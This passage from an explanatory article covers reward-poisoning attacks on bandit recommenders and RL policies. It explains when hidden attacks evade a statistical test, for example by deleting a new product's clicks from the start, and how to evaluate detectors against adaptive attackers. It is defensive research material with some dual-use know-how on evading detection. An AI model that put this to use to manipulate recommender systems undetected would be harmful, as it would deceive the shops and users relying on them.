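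The general result for UCB1 and ε-greedy has the same form. If the reward from the first item shown exceeds the target item's true average reward by more than β(1), an undetected attack almost always fails. If the gap is smaller, a hidden attack exists that usually succeeds, and the total amount by which it changes the rewards grows only logarithmically. Only the first item matters, because the attacker can use its reward as a guide to falsify the first rewards of the others. In simulations, the test quickly detected the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues, while the attack designed to stay hidden ran to the end undetected.

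This protection is much weaker for clicks. When rewards are 0 or 1, σ can be as high as 0.5, and with two items and the same δ the margin after one showing is 1.56, which is larger than the whole 0-to-1 scale. In the earlier example of two products, the attacker deleted every click on product A from the start, so A's average would stay at zero, every range would contain zero, and the test would never raise an alarm.

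An established product is safer. If A already had 1,000 honest showings and a click rate of 60%, the margin would be about 0.10. An attacker who began deleting every click would set off the alarm after about 430 more showings, before A's rate fell to the target's 40%. About 200 honest showings would rule out a hidden attack of this kind.

How much hiding limits an attacker also depends on the learning program. The same paper constructs a program that learns well when it isn't attacked, but a hidden attack can almost always redirect it, whatever the items' true averages. The paper also proves that a restriction like the one on UCB1 holds for a class of programs whose choices involve little randomness.

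In theory, PGPR is at the other extreme, because its paths include both the real user and the real product. An attack that left every user's paths unchanged would also leave the recommendations unchanged and do no harm, so a perfect path detector could catch every harmful attack. The trained detector is far from perfect, though, and an adaptive attacker needs only a harmful path that the detector classifies as normal.

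### What a sound evaluation reports

Xiong and colleagues defend simulated robots with a detector and a second network that cleans up suspicious readings, and their paper is a good model for reporting an adaptive test. They state that the attacker has access to both networks and that the largest change allowed to any reading ranges from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the robot. They report the reward without an attack, under attack with no defence, and under attack with the defence. They also repeat the attacks with an attacker who targets the whole defence.

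The adaptive test covered five robots, two policies for each and four attacks, or 40 cases. With the defence in place, switching from an unaware attacker to an adaptive one reduced reward by at most 28%, for one of the policies on a robot called Ant. This policy earned about 5,800 without an attack and 603 under attack with no defence. With the defence, it earned 3,516 against the unaware attacker and about 2,530 against the adaptive one. The defence still helped against the adaptive attacker, but testing it only against the unaware one would have overstated its benefit.

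The reward fell in only 16 of the 40 cases, and it rose in 23. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, and to the randomness in both defending networks. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a rise means that the adaptive attack was not the strongest one available. Using the lower of the rewards under the ordinary and adaptive attacks in each case would be safer.

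The false-positive rate in these tests also varied between robots. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, so that readers can compare detectors. When the attacker adapts to the detector, the damage at that rate matters more than the recall. Suppose a shop loses 40% of its clicks to an attack at full strength, which the detector stops 90% of the time, and 15% to a weaker version, which the detector stops 20% of the time. On average, the shop loses 4% of its clicks to the strong attack and 12% to the weaker one. An evaluation that covered only the strong attack would understate the loss by a factor of three.

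For PGPR, researchers could set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean paths, then tune attacks against the detector at several values of ε. After removing the flagged paths, they would report the lowest NDCG that any attack produced. For a recommender that learns from clicks, the attacker's budget would be the number of fake accounts or altered responses, and the damage would be the clicks lost, including those lost before the first alarm.
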